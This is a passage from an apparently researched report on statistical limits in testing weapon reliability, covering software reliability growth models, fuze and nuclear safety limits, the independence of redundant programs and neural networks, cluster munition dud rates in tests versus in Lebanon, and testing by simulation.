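| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Almost twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. The testing needed to add one unit to the mean time to failure rose from about 43 units between the 40th and 50th failures to about 113 between the 120th and 130th.

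This is because some faults cause failures much more often than others. A fault that causes a failure every hour will be found on the first day, while one that causes a failure every ten years will probably go undetected throughout the test. Testers therefore remove the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about every five years, and repairing any one of them would make almost no difference.

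Butler and Finelli applied this to their flight computer, which may fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008 over six recorded stages of debugging. On a line fitted to these data, each repair makes the program about four times as reliable. If that continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The 23rd would appear about once in 107 trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years.

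Five other programs from the same experiment gave between 9 and 58 faults, and finding the last one would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. A slower system might receive an input every minute, need to fail less than once in a billion hours, and run a thousand times faster in the laboratory. Finding its last fault would take 19 to 66 years, depending on the program.

These figures generously assume that the line stays straight for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even so, the model saves little testing, because it cannot predict a failure rate of one in a trillion until testers have found a fault nearly that rare, which takes roughly a trillion inputs.

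### When a fix makes things worse

A repair can introduce a new fault, for instance when a programmer corrects one calculation without knowing that another part of the program relied on the old result. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) notes that the classic Jelinski–Moranda model assumes developers correct faults instantly without adding any, although in practice they may add some. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair that does nothing is easy to model, but one that adds a fault is much harder, because the new fault could be arbitrarily bad. They also cite evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of repairs, once the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

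Even after a bad repair, a growth model's estimate continues the earlier trend until the program next fails. In a weapon, that failure may be the accident the estimate was supposed to rule out. The only way to gain confidence in the latest repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

Restarting the count after a repair can be too lenient. Salako and Muhammad recall an argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure on record and assume that the repair changed nothing. In the example that needs 4,602 successful demands with a flat prior, one failure raises the total to 9,229. A tester who restarts the count would need 9,204 in total if the failure came on the last demand, and fewer if it came earlier. With the coarse prior, the total after one failure is 52,320.

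Learned software makes the problem harder because repairing it usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour in many situations at once, including ones it used to handle well. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat every retraining as a repair and warn that reliability evidence expires when the model changes.

Pan and colleagues also looked for improvement in the records of driverless-car companies in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They measured the rate of disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode, per mile driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied more than a simple random process would produce, and after allowing for that, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement, but Zoox did not.

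With more data, growth models can make useful forecasts of such common events. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. The models' forecasts differed at first, but after a correction for past errors, most predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but reject using them to decide whether a car is safe. A driver who comes to trust the car may also intervene less often, which lowers the disengagement rate without making the car safer.

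Newer techniques improve the forecasts but still need data. Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, trained a neural network on artificial fault records because real ones are scarce in safety-critical projects. On 60 real data sets, its predictions were up to 23.3% more accurate than those of traditional growth models. But those same models generated the artificial records, so the network learned from data that followed their assumptions. Even a 23% gain is tiny compared with the factors of a thousand or a million that separate a feasible test from the strictest thresholds.

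A curve that fits the past well may still misrepresent the underlying trend. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) tested whether one statistical procedure could count how many times the trend had switched between speeding up and slowing down, using simulated failure histories for which the correct count was known. In one group of 200 histories, the procedure gave a single definite answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

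Assessors could in principle combine the two approaches by using a growth forecast as the prior for a conservative Bayesian calculation. Zhao and colleagues consider this appropriate if the growth model's predictions at 99% confidence have been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked growth models at such high confidence, and doing so would take a long series of recorded failures.

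## How do fuzes and nuclear weapons meet limits of one in a million?

Since the 1960s, armed forces have set failure limits as strict as one in a million for fuzes and nuclear weapons, and they accept weapons as meeting them. Testing directly for a rate that low is impractical, even with prior knowledge or a record of repairs. Engineers instead give each weapon several safeguards, establish a modest failure probability for each safeguard, and multiply the probabilities.

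The table lists all the numerical fuze limits in the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1316E, including those for the gun barrel. The nuclear limits come from *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's handbook on nuclear weapons. A fuze "functions" when it sets off the explosive.

| Failure | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| A fuze arms or functions before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | per fuze |
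| A fuze arms inside the gun barrel | 1 in 10,000 | per fuze |
| A fuze functions inside the gun barrel | 1 in 1,000,000 | per fuze |
| A fuze arms between launch and a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | per fuze |
| A nuclear weapon detonates in normal conditions without the proper signals | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | per weapon lifetime |
| A nuclear weapon detonates in an accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | per accident |
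| A nuclear weapon detonates after its ordinary explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in 1,000,000 | per such explosion |

A crash or a fire could cause the single-point explosion in the last row. A nuclear detonation here means any nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT.

The fuze limits stop applying once the munition is far enough away that it no longer endangers the people who fired it, so a shell that then hits a school does not violate them.

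NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4187, has the same limit of one in a million before the arming sequence starts. *Safety Assessment of Fuzing Systems Using IEC 61508* (Siebold, Larisch and Häring, 2010) compares this limit with those in IEC 61508, a civil standard for safety electronics. Converted to an hourly rate over ten years, the NATO limit is roughly two levels stricter than the civil standard's strictest level. Both standards call for at least two independent safeguards at such low rates.

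### Where the limits came from

*The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited* (Gladstone, 2003) traces the fuze rule to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army site. According to the minutes, a proper objective was a reasonably good chance that firing the whole stockpile of an item would kill nobody. They also record that a fuze with two independent safety features would meet a limit of one in five million even if each feature failed once in 2,500 times (the exact product is one in 6.25 million). Showing with 95% confidence that a single feature fails less often than that takes about 7,500 trials without a failure, which is feasible for a small mechanical part.

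The nuclear limits date from 1968. Before then, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, it was unclear whether a stated probability applied to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or to a lifetime. One early Pentagon study assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum probability of one in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 per year for atomic bombs. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, then set much stricter limits and stated their units.

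Safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories concluded at about the same time that accident records could not show whether a weapon met such limits. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 American accidents in which a weapon's explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. None caused a nuclear detonation. If each accident counts as one trial, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that the probability of a nuclear detonation is below about 9% per accident, which is some 90,000 times the limit of one in a million.

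The accident record is weaker evidence for the safety of today's weapons than even the 9% figure suggests. In the early accidents, the nuclear material was separate from the rest of the bomb, so no nuclear detonation was possible. As late as 1990, only half the stockpile had the modern safety design.

Deliberately crashing and burning weapons would not fill the gap. Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety" because destructive tests are too expensive, the facilities for them do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

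### Safeguards that don't depend on predicting the accident

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. Weaver cites a later memo about one of them by Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

Four safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times will all fail together once in a trillion times only if they fail independently. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose, so sensors that detect a drop can't distinguish the two and may all fail at once.

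Sandia's engineers then studied how parts behave in fires and crashes, and were shocked to find that circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and that impacts could force switches closed. They responded with a design called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, in which a barrier keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts that the bomb needs to detonate. Signals can pass through the barrier only through two switches called stronglinks, each of which responds to one complex pattern of pulses. A person has to enter the pattern for one stronglink, and the weapon's flight along the expected path triggers the pattern for the other. A wrong pattern locks the switch. Designers choose patterns that lightning, static electricity or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce.

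A hot enough fire will destroy any barrier. Designers therefore add a weaklink, a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the stronglinks and the barrier. By the time the fire breaches the barrier, the bomb no longer works. Engineers can measure in a furnace which part fails first, and they can rely on that order without knowing how a fire will start or how long it will burn.

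Weaver explains that the strict limits follow from combining independent subsystems. If each fails once in 1,000 times, two will both fail once in a million times, and three will all fail once in a billion. Donnell reports that Sandia requires at least three subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

Testing two safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together. To show with 95% confidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 times, testers can allow a 2.5% risk of error per safeguard. That requires 3,688 failure-free trials of each, or about 7,400 in total. Testing the combination directly against a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million.

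Fuze engineers do the same calculation with a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of faults that could arm the fuze. Its main purpose is to show that no single fault can do so. Engineers multiply the probabilities of faults that must all occur, and add the probabilities when any one of several faults is enough, with a correction for overlap. Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, writes that the probabilities for individual parts come from conservative engineering judgement, historical documents, software and a handbook on electronic components. The final figure of one in a million is therefore partly a judgement. If the estimates for two safeguards are each too low by a factor of three, their product is too low by a factor of nine.

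Every added lock can also stick. If each of two locks sticks once in 100 times, about 2% of the weapons will be duds. Weaver recounts that, for this reason, the US Army resisted an additional safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s.

### When one cause defeats two safeguards

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A single cause, such as heat, can make several of them fail together, and very few of these common-cause failures are enough to make the calculated probability much too low.

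Suppose each of two locks fails with probability p, and a fraction s of the first lock's failures have a cause that also defeats the second. The probability that both fail is then:

sp + (1 − s)p²

If two independent locks each fail once in 1,000 times, both fail once in a million times. If 1% of the first lock's failures have a cause that also makes the second fail, both fail about 11 times in a million.

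| Share of the first lock's failures that also defeat the second | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | – |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 2 times worse |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 11 times worse |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 101 times worse |

Checking for shared causes can take as many trials as testing the one-in-a-million limit directly. To show that both locks fail together less than once in a million trials, testers have to show that the second lock fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases where the first has failed. They need about 3,000 failures of the first lock to show this, and waiting for those failures to happen by themselves takes about 3 million trials.

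Testers can assess a fuze's second lock faster by deliberately disabling the first. The draft fuze standard that Janow presented requires this "subverted safety testing" to assess how robust each safety feature is. But disabling a lock by hand doesn't show whether a single cause, such as frost, would jam both locks.

The case for independence therefore rests largely on physics. Since the Second World War, fuze designers have used two different physical conditions to release the locks, for example the shock of firing and the spin of the shell. Dropping a crate might imitate the shock, but it is hard to think of anything in a depot that would imitate both. This is a good argument, although it covers only causes that somebody has thought of. Redington warns that safety-critical systems still fail in new ways, mostly involving people. In one of his examples, certified components failed because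 someone had marked them "pass".

### Why sampling the stockpile isn't enough

Engineers also test samples from the stockpile throughout the weapons' service life. This works well for reliability, where the main worry is a defect that affects many weapons. Suppose they examine 11 randomly chosen weapons a year for two years. If a tenth of the stockpile has a certain defect, the chance that at least one of the 22 has it is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%.

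If only one weapon in 1,000 has the defect, the chance of sampling a defective one falls to about 2%. A defect that rare would hardly affect the deterrent, but it would matter a great deal if it let a weapon detonate in a fire. Sampling can reveal that a lock is corroding across the whole stockpile, but it can't establish a limit of one in a million, so that claim has to be based on the design.

### Can several programs check each other's targets?

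A designer could try the same method on software that chooses targets, by having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability is about three in a trillion per input, or about one in 100 million per hour at one input a second. Without independence, the hourly figure could be from zero to about one in 100.

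John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment that Butler and Finelli summarise. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of them. Two independent versions with that failure rate would fail together about once in 2 million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments later confirmed the result.

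This is not very surprising, because programmers who have never met can misunderstand the same difficult case in the same way, whereas wires in separate boxes break mostly independently.

Butler and Finelli show why experiments can't establish that extremely reliable programs fail independently, even though they can disprove independence for fairly unreliable ones. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, there is about a 92% chance that the testers will have seen no joint failure. They might then assume independence and calculate a system failure rate of about three in 10 billion per hour, when the real rate is over 300 times higher.

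The objection also applies to fuzes, but less strongly. Butler and Finelli accept independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults in electrically isolated hardware, although they say nobody can prove it there either. They do not accept it for design errors in software or hardware. A fuze with a few moving parts has fewer places where a design error could go unnoticed.

### Do separate neural networks make the same mistakes?

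Neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so two networks might make more varied mistakes than two programmers. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this on small images. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort photographs into ten classes of animals and machines. They varied the training images, the networks' structure and the method of setting their initial values. They measured the correlation between each pair's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail on the same images.

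| Training images | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Different for each network | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the structure or the initial values made almost no difference. With different training images, each network misread about 10% of the letters. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.58 means that when one network misread a letter, the other had about a 62% chance of misreading it too, compared with 10% if the errors had been independent.

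Because some images are harder than others, Gottschalk and colleagues also grouped them by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was lowest, at roughly 0.25 to 0.45, on the images where they were least certain, and close to 1 where they were most certain. The second figure deserves some caution because it is based on few errors, some of which may come from wrong labels. Still, it suggests that two networks in a weapon couldn't be assumed to be right just because both were confident.

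Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but the individual networks got worse. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to give the full benefit of independence. The networks were small and had high error rates, and the experiments did not include physically different sensors, such as a camera and a radar. A camera and a radar fail for more varied reasons than two cameras do, so combining them is probably the best hope for redundancy in perception.

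Even a correlation of 0.01 between two subsystems' errors would be too high for the strictest limits. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled camera images it would take to show that a driverless car's perception is safe enough. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test takes 1.5 trillion images. With two independent subsystems, the number falls to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

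Someone also has to show that the correlation is low. For two subsystems that must together fail less than once in a million times, the correlation can be no more than about one in 1,000. By the paper's formula, showing this takes roughly 3 million labelled images even if the true correlation is zero, about as many as testing the whole system directly.

The designers of a stronglink can choose an opening signal that doesn't occur by accident, but the designers of a weapon that recognizes targets have no such control over what a tank or a bus looks like. An enemy can also search for a decoy that fools both networks and reuse it once it works.

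### Putting a simple lock around the software

Fuze engineers assume that software they can't trust will fail. Redington explains that the Army's fuze safety reviewers treat the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic as around 100%. The analyst then checks whether a simple device makes the outcome safe anyway. For instance, a false firing signal does no harm while a mechanical barrier separates the detonator from the main charge.

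A designer could treat a neural network that selects targets the same way, by assuming that it may try to attack anything at any moment and relying on area and time locks, or a list of no-fire zones, to block the warhead. If two independent locks each fail to enforce the boundary once in 1,000 missions, the weapon attacks outside its area at most once in a million missions. This is the strongest reply to the sceptics because it supports a very low failure rate without any claim about the network.

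The locks need the same care as those in a fuze. If both get their position from satellite navigation, an enemy who falsifies the satellite signal defeats both. A second lock could use its own motion sensors, but both would still fail if the operator typed in the wrong coordinates. An error in a shared map could affect a whole fleet. Janow's draft standard would require the control of a fuze's safety features to be functionally isolated from the munition's other processes. Under that rule, a boundary check should not run on the same computer as the network.

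How far such locks can support a safety claim depends on where the weapon operates. In an empty stretch of sea, they can provide most of the support. Suppose a civilian boat enters the area on one mission in 1,000, and the weapon would attack one such boat in 1,000. If the two events are independent, that gives one wrongful attack in a million missions. But they may share a cause, since fog that leads a fishing boat off course could also make the weapon mistake it for a patrol boat.

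The locks can do much less in a town. They cannot recognise an ambulance that drives into the permitted area, a soldier who is surrendering, or an allied vehicle that has taken a wrong turn. A no-fire list protects a hospital only if someone has put the hospital on it. A timer reduces the number of people the weapon encounters, but not the chance of a mistake in each encounter.

Suppose that without locks, a weapon would make a wrongful attack in one of every 100 engagements, and that nine in ten of those attacks would fall outside the permitted area. Perfect locks would prevent the attacks outside the area and reduce the rate to one in 1,000. Testers would still need about 3,000 realistic engagements without a wrongful attack to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about 3 million.

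## Did cluster munitions fail in war at the rates found in tests?

Cluster munitions are among the few weapons whose failure rate in tests can be compared with their failure rate in war. Each shell or rocket scatters dozens or hundreds of submunitions, so a few weeks of firing can provide thousands of trials. That is far more than the 299 trials without a dud needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. After the war, clearance teams can count the duds left on the ground.

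The duds go on killing people for years. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, counting both attacks and leftover duds. Of the casualties whose status investigators knew, 87% were civilians.

### How a submunition works

The best-documented case is the M85, a submunition that Israel Military Industries designed to avoid the high dud rates of older American ones. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study published by the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid, describes the weapon and how it works. Each submunition weighs about 300 grams, and an artillery shell of the type used in Lebanon carries 49. The gun crew sets a time fuze to open the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A small charge then pushes the submunitions out of the back, and the shell's spin throws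 them outwards.

A ribbon then unfurls from each submunition, turns it nose down and unscrews the striker, the pin that hits the detonator. This frees a slide, which the spin moves sideways until the detonator sits under the striker. The submunition is now armed, and the striker should set it off when it lands. If that fails, a slow-burning delay, called the self-destruct, should fire the detonator a few seconds later.

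The self-destruct mechanism is a limited safeguard because it uses the same detonator as the impact mechanism and works only if the submunition has armed. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong during arming, any of which can make both mechanisms fail.

### The 1% limit

The American limit dates from 2001, when Secretary of Defense William Cohen decided that submunitions produced from 2005 onwards must fail less than 1% of the time, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. His decision did not cover the existing stockpile. In 2008 the Department of Defense ruled that any cluster munition used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded on the battlefield, and allowed no waivers.

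The department reversed this policy in November 2017, a year before the deadline. As the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) explains, commanders may now use older munitions in extreme situations, and the services have no deadline for replacing them. New purchases must still meet the 1% limit or have "advanced features to minimize the risks" from duds.

Army Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) reports that the Army wants two new designs, the XM1180 and the XM1208, to replace shells with dud rates of 2% to 14%. In September 2025 the Pentagon gave the Israeli company Tomer a contract worth up to $829.1 million for the XM1208, according to a letter from members of Congress Jacobs and Houlahan (2026). Military contractors put the XM1208's dud rate below 1% "in testing conditions", Responsible Statecraft reports; makers and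 armies made similar claims about the M85.

### The M85 on the test range

When British forces fired M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74%, a figure from acceptance tests. In later tests in Norway, British stock failed 2.3% of the time in 2005, and Norwegian stock failed 2.04% of the time. The British Ministry of Defence combined the 2.3% with the older 0.74% and announced an overall rate of 1.9%.

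Norway's policy, announced to other governments in 2004, allowed a dud rate of at most 1%, so its defence minister ordered a larger trial to check whether the stockpile complied. In 2006 the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 submunitions onto a flat field of sand and gravel. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded each explosion. There were 104 duds, or 1.11%. If the submunitions failed independently, the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. Even a sample this large could not show whether the true rate was above or below 1%, but it seemed to rule out anything near 2%.

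### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006. They were a small part of the about four million submunitions it fired, most of which were older American types. King and colleagues confirmed 19 M85 strike sites, examined six in detail and found enough evidence at three to calculate a dud rate.

Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from what lay on the ground. Each shell leaves an empty body, a base section and the metal plate that pushed out the submunitions, and the body often makes a distinct crater. The researchers multiplied the number of shells by 49, the number of submunitions in each. A trained clearance team counted the duds by searching the surface and then using metal detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres. The researchers added duds that the Lebanese army had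 already removed from known positions, and one that had later exploded and killed a goat.

| Place | Shells | Submunitions | Duds | Dud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lower propellant charge | 128 | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, higher propellant charge | 64 | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site near Aytarun | 4 | 196 | 19 | about 10% |
| Lebanon, second site near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | about 12% |
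| Lebanon, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | about 12% |

The three Lebanese sites together had 42 duds among 392 submunitions, or 10.7%. At the rate found in Norway, they would have had about four duds.

Some of the researchers' choices lowered their estimate of the failure rate. When they were unsure whether three or four shells had landed, they assumed four. They also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all, because the submunitions had not caused those failures. At Bafliyah, three such shells had left another 43 duds, which were also a danger to the farmer who owns the land. Including them would raise that site's rate from 12% to 25%.

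### Could the field count be wrong?

The shell count is the obvious weak point, since a missed shell makes the dud rate look too high, but an undercount is very unlikely to be hiding a true rate of 1%. At that rate, 42 duds would require about 86 shells, and the researchers found evidence of eight. They would have had to overlook nine shells in ten, each of which should have left a steel body and a crater.

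Selection bias is a more serious problem. The researchers could only study sites that somebody had reported, and people reported sites because they found duds there. If the true rate were 1% and failures were independent, a single shell would leave no duds about 61% of the time, and nobody would report the strike. Leaving out those strikes would raise the apparent rate from 1% to about 2.6%. That is still well below 10%, although the bias could be larger if some shells were much worse than others.

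Eight shells are also too few for an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues do not claim one. A clearance group's quick look at another site suggested a failure rate of 1.5% to 3%, though the group expected a full search to find more duds. Chris Clark, who ran the United Nations mine-clearance programme in southern Lebanon, put the average at 6% or more in a 2007 news report, *Lebanon*. In Iraq, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody there kept systematic records.

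The study's sponsors had a stake in the result. Norway paid for it while leading the negotiations for a ban, and Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against these weapons. But one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian army owned a large stock of M85s. The exact failure rate in Lebanon is uncertain, but a rate near 1% looks very unlikely.

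### Older submunitions

Older American submunitions show a similar gap, though the evidence is rougher. Human Rights Watch gives a reported dud rate of 5% to 23% in test conditions for the M77, which Israel fired in large numbers from rockets. Its report *Flooding South Lebanon* cites clearance experts who thought many of the submunitions Israel used had failed about 25% of the time.

In 2023, when the United States was considering sending Ukraine shells with older submunitions, the Pentagon promised a dud rate below 2.35%, according to Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%*. *US sending cluster weapons that often fail to detonate* reported, based on the Pentagon's own statements, that the shells contained grenades with a known failure rate of 14% or more. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian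 People's Aid estimates a failure rate of at least 20% for the M42 and M46 submunitions, based on its experience of clearing them.

| Submunition | Test or official figure | Estimate from the field |
|---|---|---|
| M85 | 0.74% to 2.3% | about 10% at three sites |
| M77 | 5% to 23% | about 25%, for a mix of types |
| M42 and M46 | below 2.35% | 20% or more |

The M85 was more reliable than the older American types in Lebanon, as it had been in tests on the range. A test under artificial conditions may therefore be good enough for choosing between two designs, even when it greatly underestimates the failure rate of each.

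### What the Norwegian test left out

Whether the duds had armed helps show what went wrong. In Norway, 95 of the 104 duds had never armed, and nine had armed but failed to explode. In Lebanon, about half had armed. So unarmed duds were about five times as common in Lebanon as in Norway, and armed duds about 50 times as common.

Spin is probably a major cause of unarmed duds. A larger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, and the submunitions then knock against each other harder as they leave it. In Norway's tests, the dud rate rose once the spin exceeded about 160 turns per second. King and colleagues do not know which charges Israel used, but they estimate that the high charges armies commonly use with this type of shell would spin it at 185 to 195 turns per second. Some Israeli guns could also take a larger charge than any Norway tested.

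The ground affects how often submunitions become armed duds. Hard gravel sets off the impact mechanism so reliably that the self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. Of the 9,408 submunitions tested in Norway, only 35 needed it, and it worked in 26 of them. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 88%. The army had run one of the largest tests of a cluster munition ever held, but it still knew little about how reliably the self-destruct mechanism, which was supposed to solve the dud problem, worked.

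Soft ground, snow and vegetation cushion the landing, and ribbons catch in branches. Soft ground can't fully explain the failures in Lebanon, though, because the sites there were mostly hard and stony. If the self-destruct worked as often there as in Norway, about one armed submunition in five must have failed to explode on landing, compared with about one in 270 on the Norwegian gravel. That gap is so large that the self-destruct may also have worked less often in Lebanon. The submunitions there dated from 1990 and were about twice as old as the Norwegian ones. King and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, although they note that slow-burning delays age faster than other parts.

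People make mistakes in war that they don't make on a range. A tired crew can set the time fuze wrongly, and on a steep hillside a small map error can make the shell open too close to the ground. The Israeli crews worked in fairly easy conditions, since they fired from home territory and faced little return fire. King and colleagues expect higher failure rates with badly stored ammunition, poorly trained soldiers and muddy fields.

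Some of these conditions are missing from tests because they make the results hard to measure. The Norwegians stopped firing for a day when the wind exceeded 20 knots, because wind noise interfered with the acoustic sensors, so the trial produced no data on strong winds. In 1999 they had planted spruce trees on the range, seen no submunitions caught in them, and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but clearance teams in Lebanon found many submunitions hanging in olive trees.

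### What counts as a dud?

In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate committee, the M85's manufacturer gave a figure much lower than 1%, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% that counted only the duds that had armed. It compared this with 20% to 40% for American submunitions, figures that apparently included all duds. By the manufacturer's definition, the rate was about 0.1% in the Norwegian test and about 5% at the Lebanese sites.

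The argument for leaving out unarmed duds is that a locked slide keeps the detonator away from the striker. Norwegian researchers tested this by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds into cement mixers, one at a time, to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did.

American export law is similarly ambiguous. It allows transfers only if the submunitions, "after arming", leave no more than 1% unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments". Read literally, "after arming" may exclude from the count every submunition that fails to arm, and these made up nine in ten of the Norwegian duds. The requirement to cover all intended environments is much stricter than the usual tests on hard, level ground.

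Switzerland has said that its modified M85 differs from the one used in Lebanon, but King and colleagues answer that small changes would not affect most causes of failure. The Pentagon argued in its 2017 policy that cluster munitions may do less collateral damage than ordinary shells alone. That could be true even at a dud rate of 10%, because the comparison depends on how many ordinary shells an army would otherwise fire. The argument is a reason to accept a higher threshold but is irrelevant to whether the munition meets the present one.

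### A precise answer to the wrong question

Firing more submunitions in Norway would not have brought the test failure rate close to the rate found in Lebanon. Firing a million of them on the same gravel, with the same charges, would have cut the margin of error from 0.2 percentage points to 0.02, but the failure rates in Norway and at the Lebanese sites differed by almost ten percentage points. The Norwegian government learned more about the M85 in war from the 392 submunitions in Lebanon than from 24 times as many on the range.

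Even the 1.11% depended on the test plan. The Norwegians fired two-thirds of the shells with the lower charge. If they had fired two-thirds with the higher one, the same failure rates at each charge would have averaged 1.3%, and with only the lower charge the M85's rate would have been below the limit. The National Research Council criticises the common practice of reporting only pooled results from different conditions, because a good average can hide a condition in which the weapon often fails. Its earlier *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) explains that testers can either run most of their trials in the most likely scenario and learn its failure rate well, or spread them over many scenarios and learn a little about each.

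The M85's decline fits the pattern in the 44 Army systems from 1995 to 2004, which were generally much less reliable in operational tests than in developmental ones. An operational test with ordinary crews on rough ground would probably have exposed part of the M85's problem, but it might have missed the effects of age. The National Research Council warns that operational tests are too short to reveal faults from ageing or long exposure to the environment.

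The XM1208 is more likely to meet its promised dud rate. It carries only nine submunitions, each designed to explode about 1.5 metres above the ground, so detonation depends less on the surface below. The Defense Post lists four backups in case this proximity fuze fails: an impact fuze, a slow-burning delay and two electronic fuzes. Even at a 10% dud rate, one shell would leave about one dud, compared with ten from an older shell whose 72 submunitions fail 14% of the time. Firing a year's production of 30,000 XM1208 shells would still leave 27,000 duds at a 10% rate, or 2,700 at 1%.

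Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, rejects the idea that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It gives no field counts for newer designs, so its conclusion is a prediction from past experience when applied to the XM1208.

The XM1208's tests could easily have the same blind spot as the M85's. If the proximity fuze works 99% of the time, a trial of 10,000 submunitions will test the backups only about 100 times. Testers could learn more by disabling the proximity fuze in some submunitions and firing them into mud, snow and trees. Finding and digging out the duds would be slow and dangerous, which is one reason armies prefer to test on bare gravel.

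## Can simulation supply the missing trials?

In a simulator, testers can add the strong wind and mud missing from Norway's M85 trials, as well as trees and an enemy. They can also repeat an engagement a million times without using up a missile.

In the accelerated tests that Butler and Finelli considered, a system that acts rarely needs far less testing time. At one input a month, their limit of one failure in 10 billion hours allows one failure in about 14 million inputs. With a tenth of a second per test input, the average wait for the first failure is:

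| Inputs in real use | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 32 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

A zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes three times as long, or 48 days for the system that acts once a month.

A weapon that rarely has to choose a target is easier to test only if the limit is per hour. If the limit is one wrongful attack in a million engagements, the test takes 3 million simulated engagements, however rarely the weapon fights. At a tenth of a second each, that is three and a half days. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to run, and a realistic engagement with simulated camera images might take ten minutes. The test would then last 57 years on one computer, or three weeks on a thousand. Three weeks is practical, but for a limit of one in a billion, the thousand computers would need 57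 years, so engineers have looked for methods that need fewer runs.

### Making failures more common

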